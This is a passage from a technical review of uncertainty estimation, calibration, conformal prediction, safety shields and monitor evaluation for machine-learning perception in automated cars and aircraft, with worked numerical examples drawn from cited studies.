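$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.1\%$$

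A single error would have raised the bound to 0.16%. With no errors in $n$ cases, the bound is about $3/n$. In the example with the shape at the lane edge, the car should brake if the chance that the shape is a person is above 0.1%, so 3,000 cases without an error are barely enough to let the car drive past something labelled "bin".

A bound of one error in a million takes 3 million error-free cases in the leaf. A tree that asks eight questions in a row can have 256 leaves, which would need about 770 million such cases in all. The component would also have to err far less often than the bound allows. If it erred once in a million cases, it would have only a 5% chance of handling 3 million cases without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would have to err only about once in 28 million.

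Published wrappers fall far short of this. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) describes one for traffic signs, with a tree up to eight questions deep, at least 200 calibration cases in each leaf and 99.9% confidence. Even with no errors, a leaf of 200 cases can't support a bound below 3.4%. The high confidence makes sense because a tree that deep can have 256 leaves, and at 95% confidence, chance alone could make about 13 of their bounds too low.

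The cases must also be independent, and successive video frames are not. Patel and Jung used nuScenes, a public driving dataset whose validation set has 6,019 labelled frames from 150 recordings. Successive frames in a recording are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same place. An error-free run would support a bound of 0.05% if every frame counted as a separate case, but only 2% if every recording counted once. Patel and Jung argue for counting recordings unless someone has shown that the frames are independent.

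The tree itself has two weaknesses. If it splits at 15 metres, the uncertainty can jump when a pedestrian's measured distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother replacements. Random forests, which average over many trees, did best, but all five were slower and harder to interpret. The second weakness is more serious, because the leaves cover only the conditions that engineers thought to measure. The costumed figure at the lane edge in good light falls in the same leaf as ordinary pedestrians and gets the same low uncertainty. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) choose the conditions more systematically, by working backwards from the hazards of an automated parking system. They then combine the conditions in a network of conditional probabilities instead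 of a tree. That should leave fewer gaps, but it still can't account for a condition nobody listed.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels. Suppose engineers have 999 labelled examples that the network did not train on, and want the set to omit the correct label at most 5% of the time. For each example, they calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label. They sort the scores and take the 950th smallest as a cut-off. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

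If the cut-off is 0.97, any label with a probability of at least 3% enters the set, so the shape at the lane edge gets the set {bin, person}. A planner could then allow only actions that are acceptable for both.

If the new image could trade places with any of the 999 calibration images without changing the statistics, an assumption called exchangeability, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are poor, although the sets will then be large and unhelpful. Small error rates again require a lot of data. To miss the true label at most once in a million times without listing every possible label, engineers need at least 999,999 calibration examples.

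A set of labels for a detected shape does not help a person whom the detector never marked. Conformal risk control deals with this by calibrating the confidence threshold above which the detector reports an object. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, use the highest threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed per image in $n$ calibration images and $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable share. With 100 images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss 19.2% in calibration. The extra 0.8 points are a safety margin for having only 100 images.

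### Testing calibration

To test whether stated probabilities match reality, engineers sort outputs into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that was correct. The expected calibration error combines the gaps into one number:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of outputs, acc is the share of outputs in that bin that are correct, and conf is their average confidence.

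Because the calibration error weights each bin by its number of outputs, it can obscure a large error in a small bin. For example, software might output "no person" 10,000 times. In 9,900 of these outputs it states an uncertainty of 0.1%, and about 10 are wrong, as expected. In the other 100 it states 1%, but 20 are wrong. The calibration error is only 0.0019, which looks excellent, yet the small bin contains two thirds of the missed people. A test should therefore report each bin, particularly those near the threshold for action, and include many cases there. Even among 10,000 outputs at 0.1%, where ten errors are expected, anything from about 4 to 16 would be unsurprising.

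Good calibration isn't enough either. If a component gave every output an uncertainty of 5%, and 5% of its outputs were wrong, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the figure would be useless for deciding when to brake. Statisticians call the missing quality sharpness. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) advises setting acceptance criteria before choosing an estimator, and concentrating tests on safety-critical scenes and on the transition to unfamiliar ones.

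### Night, rain and faulty sensors

A guarantee that holds on average can fail badly in rare conditions. If 95% of driving is in easy conditions with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5% is on rainy nights with an error rate of 10%, the average is just under 1%, so the component passes a 1% limit. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about conformal sets, which can reach 90% coverage by always succeeding on familiar cases and always failing on unfamiliar ones. The average guarantee also no longer holds if conditions become harder than they were in calibration, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also acknowledges.

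Taylor and colleagues set a detector's threshold on clear days so that it would miss at most 20% of objects, which is already a lenient limit. At night it missed 28 to 36%. Calibrating separately for night-time conditions brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to act on. Separate calibration also requires the car to recognise the condition it is in, and their camera-based weather estimators failed to identify fog.

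Weighted conformal prediction, another correction for changed conditions, gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. In the 2026 engineering benchmark, it gave no answer on up to 76% of cases because too few calibration cases were similar enough.

Calibration error can miss the problem entirely. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Accuracy was lowest at night, as measured by a standard score that falls with both missed objects and false boxes.

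| Detector | Calibration error, clear day | Calibration error, night | Fall in accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.26 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.58 | 63% |

The three YOLO detectors appear slightly better calibrated at night, although their accuracy more than halved. YOLO11m found 55% of people on clear days and 36% at night. Calibration can appear to improve because the calibration error is calculated only from the boxes a detector outputs, which leaves out the people it misses. Anyone who reads "calibration unaffected by darkness" in a safety case should ask for the miss rate.

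Recalibration helps in bad conditions, but leaves more error than in good ones. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera-based and a laser-based detector on normal data, then on the same data with ten kinds of artificial corruption. Without correction, corruption raised the calibration error from 8.6% to 13.0% for the cameras and from 15.5% to 22.5% for the laser. After isotonic regression for each class of object, the error was 3.0% for the cameras and 1.9% for the laser on normal data, but 7.4% and 7.1% on corrupted data. They also built a correction that accounts for how closely each object resembles the training examples. It barely improved on isotonic regression under corruption (7.2% and 6.9%), but did better when they calibrated the camera-based detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error was 3.6% instead of 5.1%.

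In clear weather, Patel and Jung chose an uncertainty threshold meant to keep wrong boxes below 10% of those the system accepted. In rain, the share was 17%, though this figure is rough because the rain data came from only 24 recordings. A different common test, which checks how well the uncertainty figure separates right boxes from wrong ones, would miss this failure because the figure separated them as well as before. The share rose because the detector produced more wrong boxes and they were spread differently over the frames. Some transferred thresholds did keep wrong boxes below a stricter limit of 1%, but they also discarded at least 71% of the correct boxes.

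### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A monitor is a component that judges during operation whether the system should use a perception output. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) explains why a monitor should not aim to reject whatever is unlike the training data, since a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and can also make mistakes on familiar ones.

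One example is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, with 93.7% accuracy on ordinary test images and 80.4% on moderately brightened ones. If a monitor perfectly distinguished 1,000 ordinary images from 1,000 brightened ones and rejected all the brightened ones, it would reject 804 correct answers, which lowers availability, and let through 63 wrong ones, which lowers safety. Brightness also changes gradually, so it is unclear where "unfamiliar" begins.

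In experiments with 27 data sets and two network designs, Guérin and colleagues found that a monitor's excellent score for spotting unfamiliar images could give a false impression of safety. Nor could these scores be used to tell which monitor was best at catching errors. The researchers recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, which is easy to measure when the test images have labels.

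*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many monitors test whether the network's internal features look unusual or whether its confidence is low, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell people from bins may have no features that distinguish a dog from a person, and a monitor relying on those features then can't flag the dog as unfamiliar. Conformal prediction doesn't help either, because if "dog" is not among the labels, no prediction set can include it.

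Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a change in the relation between inputs and true values if the inputs looked the same as before. The 2026 engineering benchmark concludes that this is the most dangerous kind of change for a deployed model. In its air-quality data, the share of true values inside the predicted ranges fell within the first weeks of use and stayed low. Only correct answers collected after deployment can expose such a change, so checks of the uncertainty figure have to continue once the system is in service.

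### Checking a runway against its known shape

When engineers know facts about a scene in advance, they can use them as another check. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) uses a runway's known dimensions to test a network that helps an aircraft work out its position during an approach.

The network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image. For each coordinate it outputs a best estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which describes the likely size of the error. In training, it minimises

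$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

where $y$ is the true coordinate. A small $\sigma$ is costly if the error turns out to be large, while a large $\sigma$ always costs something through the logarithm. The best strategy is to state the typical size of the error. A second program then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, giving less weight to uncertain ones.

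On validation images from a public data set of runway approaches, the version studied most closely had an average error of 0.8 pixels and a typical stated standard deviation of about 1 pixel. Valentin and colleagues found the stated uncertainties well calibrated but slightly too small, and suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. The increase matters little for everyday errors, since a range meant to contain 95% of them would contain 90% without it, but it matters much more for large ones. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an error of at least five stated standard deviations should occur about once in 1.7 million measurements, but would really occur about once in 32,000.

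The consistency check adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to spot a faulty satellite. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two pieces of information for checking. The system calculates where the corners should appear from the estimated position and orientation, and compares this with where the network put them. It divides each difference by its stated standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for having fitted the position and orientation to the same corners. If the total is too large to be explained by chance, the system rejects the whole measurement. For a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the limit would be 13.8.

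In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position can make a runway of known length look like that. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into all the validation images, the check clearly separated the images with the error from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check catches gross errors of that type. They did not report results for smaller errors, and they note that the system still needs validation on real-world images.

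They added the check because they did not trust the stated uncertainties in off-nominal scenes, which are outside what the network handles well. In those scenes, the network could be badly wrong and still report low uncertainty. The check has some of the same weakness because it uses those uncertainties. If they are too small, it raises false alarms, and if they are too large, it misses real faults. It also becomes less sensitive when the corner errors are correlated, and in the extreme case a wrong position fits all four corners perfectly. A camera knocked slightly out of alignment could cause this, because it shifts the whole runway in the image just as a small turn of the aircraft would. Detecting such an error requires a measurement from something other than the camera.

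## Responses between carrying on and stopping

Besides stopping, a vehicle can respond to an uncertain output by replacing the value with a more pessimistic one, ruling out only the actions that the uncertainty makes dangerous, or leaving more room. These responses have the advantage of usually keeping the vehicle moving, but they rely on the uncertainty estimate. If that estimate is wrong, the vehicle can leave too short a gap or pass too close to an obstacle.

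### Four ways to use a doubtful estimate

The following vehicle in the earlier example needs to know how well the leader's tyres grip the road. Groß and colleagues set the highest possible friction coefficient at 1.1. A follower that always assumes 1.1 is safe but leaves a long gap. A learned component could estimate the real value, say 0.64, which is typical of wet asphalt. Suppose, for illustration, that its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.04, and that the designer accepts a one-in-a-million chance of using a value that is too low.

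The simplest of the four patterns that Groß and colleagues describe replaces a doubtful value with the worst case. The component reports its estimate plus a fixed margin, for example 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82, along with the probability that the true value is higher still. Since 0.18 is 4.5 standard deviations, that probability is 3.4 in a million. This probability is over the limit, so the follower assumes the worst case, 1.1. The follower discards an estimate that narrowly misses the limit just as it would a wild guess.

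In a variant, the limit depends on the situation. In the paper's simulation, the limit is a chance of one in 100,000 while a human driver supervises the vehicle, and one in a million otherwise. A chance of 3.4 in a million is therefore acceptable under supervision, and the follower can use 0.82. The limit could also be looser at very low speed, where a rear-end collision would do less harm.

The follower can do better if the component reports its whole distribution. The system then picks the lowest value that meets the limit:

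$$\mu_{\text{safe}} = \hat{\mu} + z\sigma$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $z$ is the number of standard deviations that leaves the accepted probability in the upper tail. For an accepted probability of one in a million, $z$ is 4.75 and the result is 0.83. For one in 100,000, they are 4.26 and 0.81. The margin widens smoothly as the estimate gets worse. The fourth pattern combines this margin with a limit that depends on the situation.

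At 70 km/h, a lead vehicle with a friction coefficient of 1.1 could stop in 17.5 metres, and one with 0.83 in 23.2 metres, so using the estimate shortens the gap by 5.7 metres. Accepting ten times the risk shortens it by only about another half a metre, because the tail of a normal distribution falls steeply. In a sensitivity analysis, Groß and colleagues likewise found that the threshold hardly matters when the component is accurate. Adjusting the threshold to the situation helps most when the component is imprecise.

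Situation-dependent limits can also lead to safety requirements that are too weak. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades each hazard partly by how often the situation arises. Groß and colleagues cite its warning that an overly detailed list of situations must not lower the required safety level inappropriately. For example, a hazard might be present in 10% of driving. If an engineer splits it into 100 equally common situations, such as "wet bend at dusk behind a lorry", each covers 0.1% of driving and may look rare enough for a weaker requirement, even though the total danger is the same.

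### What the patterns gained in a simulated platoon

Groß and colleagues simulated two vehicles in a platoon, a group that drives close together to save road space. Both drove at the same speed, between 60 and 80 km/h, and a driver supervised half the time. Average friction ranged from 0.8 on dry asphalt to 0.14 on ice. The standard deviation of the friction estimate ranged from 0.02 in perfect conditions to 0.075 on ice. The weather was mostly dry, but the assumed frequencies of the weather conditions add up to 465 days a year, so they only make sense as relative weights. The table gives the average gap the follower needed.

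| How the follower sets the leader's friction | Gap, 0.1 s reaction time | Gap, 0.8 s reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Always the worst case | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Estimate with one uncertainty figure fixed at design time | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Replace doubtful values, fixed limit | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Replace doubtful values, limit depends on situation | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Margin from the distribution, fixed limit | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
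| Margin from the distribution, limit depends on situation | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern shortened the gap by 4.31 metres, or 29%. With a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds, it saved the same distance, but this was only 13% of a much longer gap. Nearly half of the saving came from using the whole distribution instead of replacing doubtful values. Adjusting the limit to the situation added only 27 centimetres, so a designer who wants to be cautious about the ISO warning can keep a fixed limit and lose little.

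Some friction estimates bring no gain. With an estimate of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the one-in-a-million value is about 1.38. This exceeds the physical maximum of 1.1, so the follower has to assume 1.1, as it would with no estimate. This is worth checking before building the component, because most driving is on dry roads, where friction is already close to the maximum.

The simulation overstates the benefit of the patterns because it calculates the uncertainty from the same distribution that generates the friction, so the stated uncertainty is always exactly right. The 4.31 metres are therefore the benefit of a perfect uncertainty figure. The simulation also assumes that every other quantity in the gap formula is either perfectly measured or set to its worst case, and it does not model vehicles joining or leaving the platoon.

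In a real vehicle, several quantities would be uncertain at once. If five of them share a probability limit of one in a million equally, each gets one in five million, and the margins grow. One quantity may fall well below its share while another slightly exceeds its own. Groß and colleagues suggest combining the uncertainties first and applying the limit to the final gap.

They don't specify how errors in successive estimates are related, which affects what "one in a million" means. If the component makes ten estimates a second and the errors are independent, the follower will use too low a value about once every 28 hours of driving, probably for too short a time to matter. If errors persist from one estimate to the next, they will occur less often, but each will last longer and be more dangerous.

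### Allowing only actions that are safe in every plausible state

Friction is an easy case because more grip for the leader is always worse for the follower. Many outputs have no value that is always the worst. If an aircraft could be too far left or too far right of a taxiway's centreline, steering right corrects the first error but worsens the second.

A more general rule is to allow an action only if it is safe in every state that the perception output leaves plausible. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* applies this rule to cars and requires different levels of certainty for different questions. The car must be able to tell at all times whether something is blocking its lane, with an error probability of $10^{-9}$. The requirement is looser for telling whether the obstruction is stationary or a vehicle driving ahead: an error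 probability of $10^{-4}$, 90% of the time. When the car can't tell, it can treat the obstruction as stationary and stop. Mistakes that leave the set of safe actions unchanged, such as confusing a bin with a bollard, don't matter for safety.

Software that removes unsafe actions before the controller can carry them out is called a shield. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built one for an aircraft that follows a taxiway's centreline by camera. They divided the aircraft's position into 15 states (five distances from the centreline and three headings) and gave it three actions: left, right and straight on. The shield works in two stages:

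1. Before operation, software works out which actions are acceptable in each state if the state is known. An action is acceptable if, with the best possible steering afterwards, the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within a short horizon stays below a limit.
2. In operation, conformal prediction turns each camera image into a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set.

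Scarbro and colleagues proved a limit on the probability of failure over a whole run, but only for an aircraft that always knows its state, starts safely and never runs out of allowed actions. If each action may carry a 10% risk, the limit after 30 steps is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or 96%, which is too high to be reassuring. For an aircraft that relies on the camera, they would like to guarantee that each allowed action is acceptable with at least the chosen probability, but they could not, because the shield changes which positions the aircraft visits, and the calibration images no longer represent what the camera will see.

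The shield was tested with 5,500 images from a small simulated robot that stood in for the aircraft. Raising the conformal confidence from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures but enlarged the sets of possible positions. If a set contains both "far left" and "far right", there may be no action that suits both, which leaves the aircraft stuck. At 95%, the shielded aircraft finished more runs than one that acted on every camera reading as if it were correct. At the higher levels, it finished fewer runs than the unshielded aircraft because it was very likely to get stuck.

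### Keeping the probabilities

The conformal shield does not use earlier images, and it treats all the states in a set alike, even if one is far more likely than the rest. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that uses both earlier images and the relative likelihood of states. Like the collision-avoidance system for aircraft, this shield maintains a belief about the true state and updates it after every action and camera output.

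To update a belief, the shield needs the rate at which the perception component gives each output in each state. Engineers can only estimate these rates from a limited number of labelled images, so Scarbro and Mangal give each rate a confidence interval. This produces a set of beliefs instead of one. The shield allows an action only if the action's probability of being safe is at least $\beta$ under every belief in the set.

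Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states, which could be "left of the centreline" and "right of the centreline". Suppose the probability of "left" is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 when the camera software outputs "left". It gives this output 70 to 90% of the time when the aircraft is on the left, and 20 to 40% of the time when it is on the right. The most pessimistic combination gives a new probability of

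$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

and the most optimistic gives 0.87. If steering right is safe only from the left, the shield allows it when $\beta$ is 0.5 and blocks it when $\beta$ is 0.6. With many states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute. The method therefore encloses it in a simpler, larger set, which can block a safe action but never lets through one that should fail the test.

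The guarantee now accounts for the camera's errors. The designer chooses the probability that the intervals computed from the labelled images contain the true rates. If they do, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with a probability of at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that an acceptable action keeps the system safe when the state is known. In the tests $\gamma$ was 1, so with $\beta = 0.95$ the guarantee over 20 steps was 36%. With these settings, 66% of simulated runs avoided failure. A guarantee of 99% over 20 steps would need $\beta$ to be about 0.9995, and few actions would meet that requirement with a noisy camera. The guarantee does not hold if fog or darkness pushes the true rates outside the intervals.

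The table compares shields on 200 simulated runs each, using the setting that gave each shield the fewest failures. In the obstacle test, a vehicle crosses a grid of 49 cells but receives only three different observations. The last two rows use camera data from the 2025 taxiing study.

| Test | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
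| Taxiing | One belief | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | Set of beliefs | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | One belief | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles | Set of beliefs | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Taxiing, 2025 data | Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Taxiing, 2025 data | Set of beliefs | 32% | 46% | 22% |

In the first taxiing test, the shield using a set of beliefs had fewer failures and more finished runs than the one using a single belief. In the obstacle test, it avoided failures largely by getting stuck. It was too slow to run on the remaining two tests, one of which had 344 states. The other was a pole-balancing test in which each observation almost revealed the state. The simpler shields all finished 97 to 99% of runs in that test, so there was little room for improvement.

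Scarbro and Mangal regard the conformal shield as the coarser tool, since it avoids failures mainly by blocking most runs. By the expected-cost rule, however, it does better than the set of beliefs on the 2025 data once a failure is about twice as bad as getting stuck, and leaving a taxiway is surely much worse than waiting on one. But staying parked does better than the conformal shield once a failure is 1.2 times as bad as getting stuck, and better than the set of beliefs at 1.7 times, so the perception in these tests was too poor to taxi on with either shield. The simulation replaced each blocked action with a random allowed one, and the results might improve if it chose the safest instead.

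### Keeping a way out

An aircraft on a taxiway can stop and wait for another image or a person if the system allows no other action. An aircraft on approach can't stop, and a car sometimes can't, so the designer must make sure that these systems always have at least one allowed action.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that allow an action only if a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, will still work afterwards. If the next action fails this test, the vehicle carries out the backup it already has. The vehicle must therefore stay where that particular backup works, which may rule out places where a more sophisticated manoeuvre would keep it safe. The guarantee also depends on accurate knowledge of the vehicle's position and how it will respond to the brakes.

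A branching plan instead prepares for several outcomes. The car plans one path for "it's a person" and another for "it's a bin", both with the same first stretch, and commits to one only when it can tell which is true. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, can brake at 4 m/s², and is 40 metres from the unidentified shape, the shared stretch can last 1.1 seconds. Easing off at 1 m/s² extends the stretch to 1.6 seconds, and the car loses only 6 km/h if the shape turns out to be a bin. The extra half second gives the car time to take several more camera images. Near a junction, the same method can ensure that each branch ends somewhere the car can safely stop.

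The car still needs a rule for when to treat an uncertainty as resolved. Zheng and colleagues give the example of treating another driver's intention as known once its probability exceeds 95%, and note that this relies on good calibration. For a possible pedestrian, 95% would be far too low. If the car dropped the "person" branch once it was 95% sure that no person was there, it would be accepting a 5% chance of a person, about fifty times the braking threshold in the earlier example. The probability at which the car may drop a branch should depend on the harm that branch guards against.

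Branching plans also protect only against outcomes that someone included. A vehicle that instead waits until the danger appears may by then be unable to prevent a collision. According to the review, designers mostly have vehicles react to internal faults, such as a failed sensor, once they are detected, and increasingly use branching plans for the behaviour of other road users.

### Acting on the riskiest plausible reading

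Shields and branching plans change what the vehicle may do. Another option is to leave the controller unchanged and alter its inputs. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) tests this in a simulated car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. Learned components estimate the car's position in the lane, its heading and that distance.

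The correction uses a second learned model, which generates a range of true situations that could have produced these estimates. The system picks the riskiest of these in which the car can still be kept safe, such as the one with the shortest plausible gap, and the controller acts as if it were real. Miao and colleagues trained the model on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, collected over three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather.

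The 54 scenarios covered every combination of three road layouts, three controllers and six weather conditions. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the learned components, it crashed or left its lane in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain, but in none of the nine with clear weather. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of the 45 fog and rain scenarios (73%) and in all nine clear ones.

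The correction is proven to preserve safety if the range always contains the true situation and if any action that is safe in a riskier situation is also safe in a less risky one. In tests on new data, the range contained the truth only 91.2% of the time. Miao and colleagues found that the true situation was outside the range in all 12 scenarios that the correction failed to rescue.

The second condition suits the gap to the vehicle ahead, since braking hard enough for a short gap is also enough for a long one. It suits lane position less well, because if the car might be at either edge of the lane, the two possibilities are equally risky but need opposite steering.

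The correction's success also depended heavily on the controller. All three controllers failed in the same 15 bad-weather scenarios. With identical perception, the same correction rescued all 15 with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. A team that tested only the first controller would have reported complete success. Different controllers take the car into different positions, and the range may be reliable in only some of them.

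In the rescued scenarios, the corrected car took 2.8% longer than it would have with perfect perception. The uncorrected car never finished these scenarios safely, so its times can't serve as a baseline. In clear weather, where the uncorrected car drove safely, the corrected car still took about 2.6% longer than with perfect perception. The delay is small and hardly varies with conditions, so most of it comes from having the correction at all, even when the car doesn't need it.

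### Margins that grow with uncertainty

The most familiar response to doubt is to leave more room. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) enlarges each obstacle by a radius that covers the error in its position with a chosen probability, then plans a path around the enlarged shape.

Suppose a person is at the lane edge and the estimate of their position has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in each direction. If the errors are normal, the 99% radius is 0.9 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 1.6 metres to spare, so it can pass without leaving its lane. If the standard deviation doubles, the radius becomes 1.8 metres and the car has to stop or change lanes. A growing margin therefore rules out actions gradually, but it eventually leaves none, as a strict shield does.

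In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) measured both effects of such margins. They trained a network to locate small round obstacles from laser scans, then had a simulated model racing car drive around much larger squares, triangles and stars. A safety filter adjusted the steering and speed to avoid collisions. Two versions of the filter added a margin equal to the network's uncertainty score times a constant. The constant was the largest ratio of error to score in a set of familiar examples, after removing outliers. The two versions differed only in where the score came from. They tested each filter in 1,000 runs.

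| Margin | Reached the goal | Deadlocked | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| From a score for a single network | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| From disagreement within an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

Both margins prevented every collision, and no collisions in 1,000 runs supports a collision rate of at most 0.3% in these conditions. But the car using the ensemble got stuck two times out of three, while the other nearly always arrived. The ensemble was better at telling unfamiliar obstacles from familiar ones, but its score rose so much for the new shapes that the margin left no way through. A designer who chose the uncertainty estimator by how well it spots unfamiliar inputs would therefore have picked the ensemble.

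The constant mattered just as much. The single-network version deadlocked in 71.7% of runs when Yun and Azizan kept the outliers (examples with an unusually low uncertainty score but a noticeable error), compared with 3.9% when they removed them.

In the better result, the single-network margin was large enough to cover the error in the obstacle's distance only 21% of the time. The car still avoided collisions, perhaps because the filter treated every obstacle as the circle that encloses it, which leaves spare room around a square or a star. With a different shape of obstacle or a tighter track, the same margins might not be enough.

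A second test simulated a four-legged robot with a camera in fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in none with either margin. It had no goal to reach, so the test could not measure how often it would have got stuck.

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested how sensitive a driving system is to the size of its margins. Their planner avoids the region where, according to a learned predictor, another vehicle will be with a chosen probability. They changed the size of this region by multiplying the predicted variance by factors from a quarter to five. With the better of two predictors, the overall driving score was highest at a third of the original variance (0.77, against 0.73 with the variance unchanged), which suggests that the predicted variance was too large. At a quarter, the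 car made more progress along its route (0.70 instead of 0.60), but the average time to a potential collision fell from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds.

Larger margins showed no sign of making the car safer. When the stated variance was multiplied by two to five, the average time to a potential collision was 1.8 to 2.4 seconds, shorter than with the variance unchanged. These averages have standard errors of about 0.7 seconds, so their exact order is unreliable. A car that leaves a lot of room around one vehicle may have to swerve or move closer to another.

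With the other predictor, rescaling had no consistent effect on progress or time to collision, and the best score was 0.58. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to calibration, but their results suggest another cause. Both predictors had a calibration error of 0.13 over the eight-second predictions on the driving benchmark, but the better one concentrated its probability in smaller regions and gave more of it to what actually happened. Rescaling changes only the width of a margin, so it can't correct one that is in the wrong place.

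When the margin is in the right place, how much protection it gives depends on calibration. As with the runway network, slightly understating the uncertainty matters most for rare, large errors. If the true standard deviation in the friction example is 0.048 instead of the stated 0.04, the chance that the leader's grip exceeds 0.83 is about one in 27,000 rather than one in a million.

The harm from an overconfident uncertainty figure depends on what the vehicle would do without it. The platoon follower starts from the worst case and uses the figure to justify a shorter gap, so overconfidence makes it less safe than having no estimate. *VLM-CASE* (2026) instead starts from a following distance based on speed and braking strength, and adds a margin as visibility worsens. The margin is zero in perfect visibility, small after a mild loss, and close to its maximum after a severe one. If the visibility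 estimate is too optimistic, the car loses the extra margin but keeps the basic distance. That distance still depends on an accurate value for braking strength, which *VLM-CASE* adjusts to the reported state of the road surface.

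## Measuring how much availability caution costs

Most of the responses described above give up some service for safety. In Yun and Azizan's tests, for example, one safety margin prevented every collision but left the car stuck two times out of three. To choose between responses, a designer has to measure both the safety gained and the service lost. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures for monitors, which accept or reject each perception output.

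### Gain, hazard and cost

Safety gain is the danger that a monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the useful service lost because of the monitor. To define them, Guerin and colleagues score what happens after each output in two ways. The safety return $R^S$ is higher the more safely things go, and the mission return $R^M$ is higher the more of its task the system completes. Let $f$ be the perception component, $m$ the monitor and $f^*$ a perfect perception component. Averaged over the operating domain, the measures are

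$$\text{SG} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f,m} - R^S_f\big], \quad \text{RH} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{f,m}\big], \quad \text{AC} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^M_f - R^M_{f,m}\big]$$

Adding the first two cancels the term for the monitored system:

$$\text{SG} + \text{RH} = \mathbb{E}\big[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_f\big]$$

The right-hand side is the hazard without a monitor, so gain and residual hazard must add up to the same total for every monitor tested with the same detector on the same images. Readers can use this to check published results.

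Nobody can calculate these returns exactly for a car in traffic, so many studies count labelled test outputs instead. The safety gain is then the share of outputs that are wrong and rejected, the residual hazard is the share that are wrong and accepted, and the availability cost is the share that are right and rejected.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

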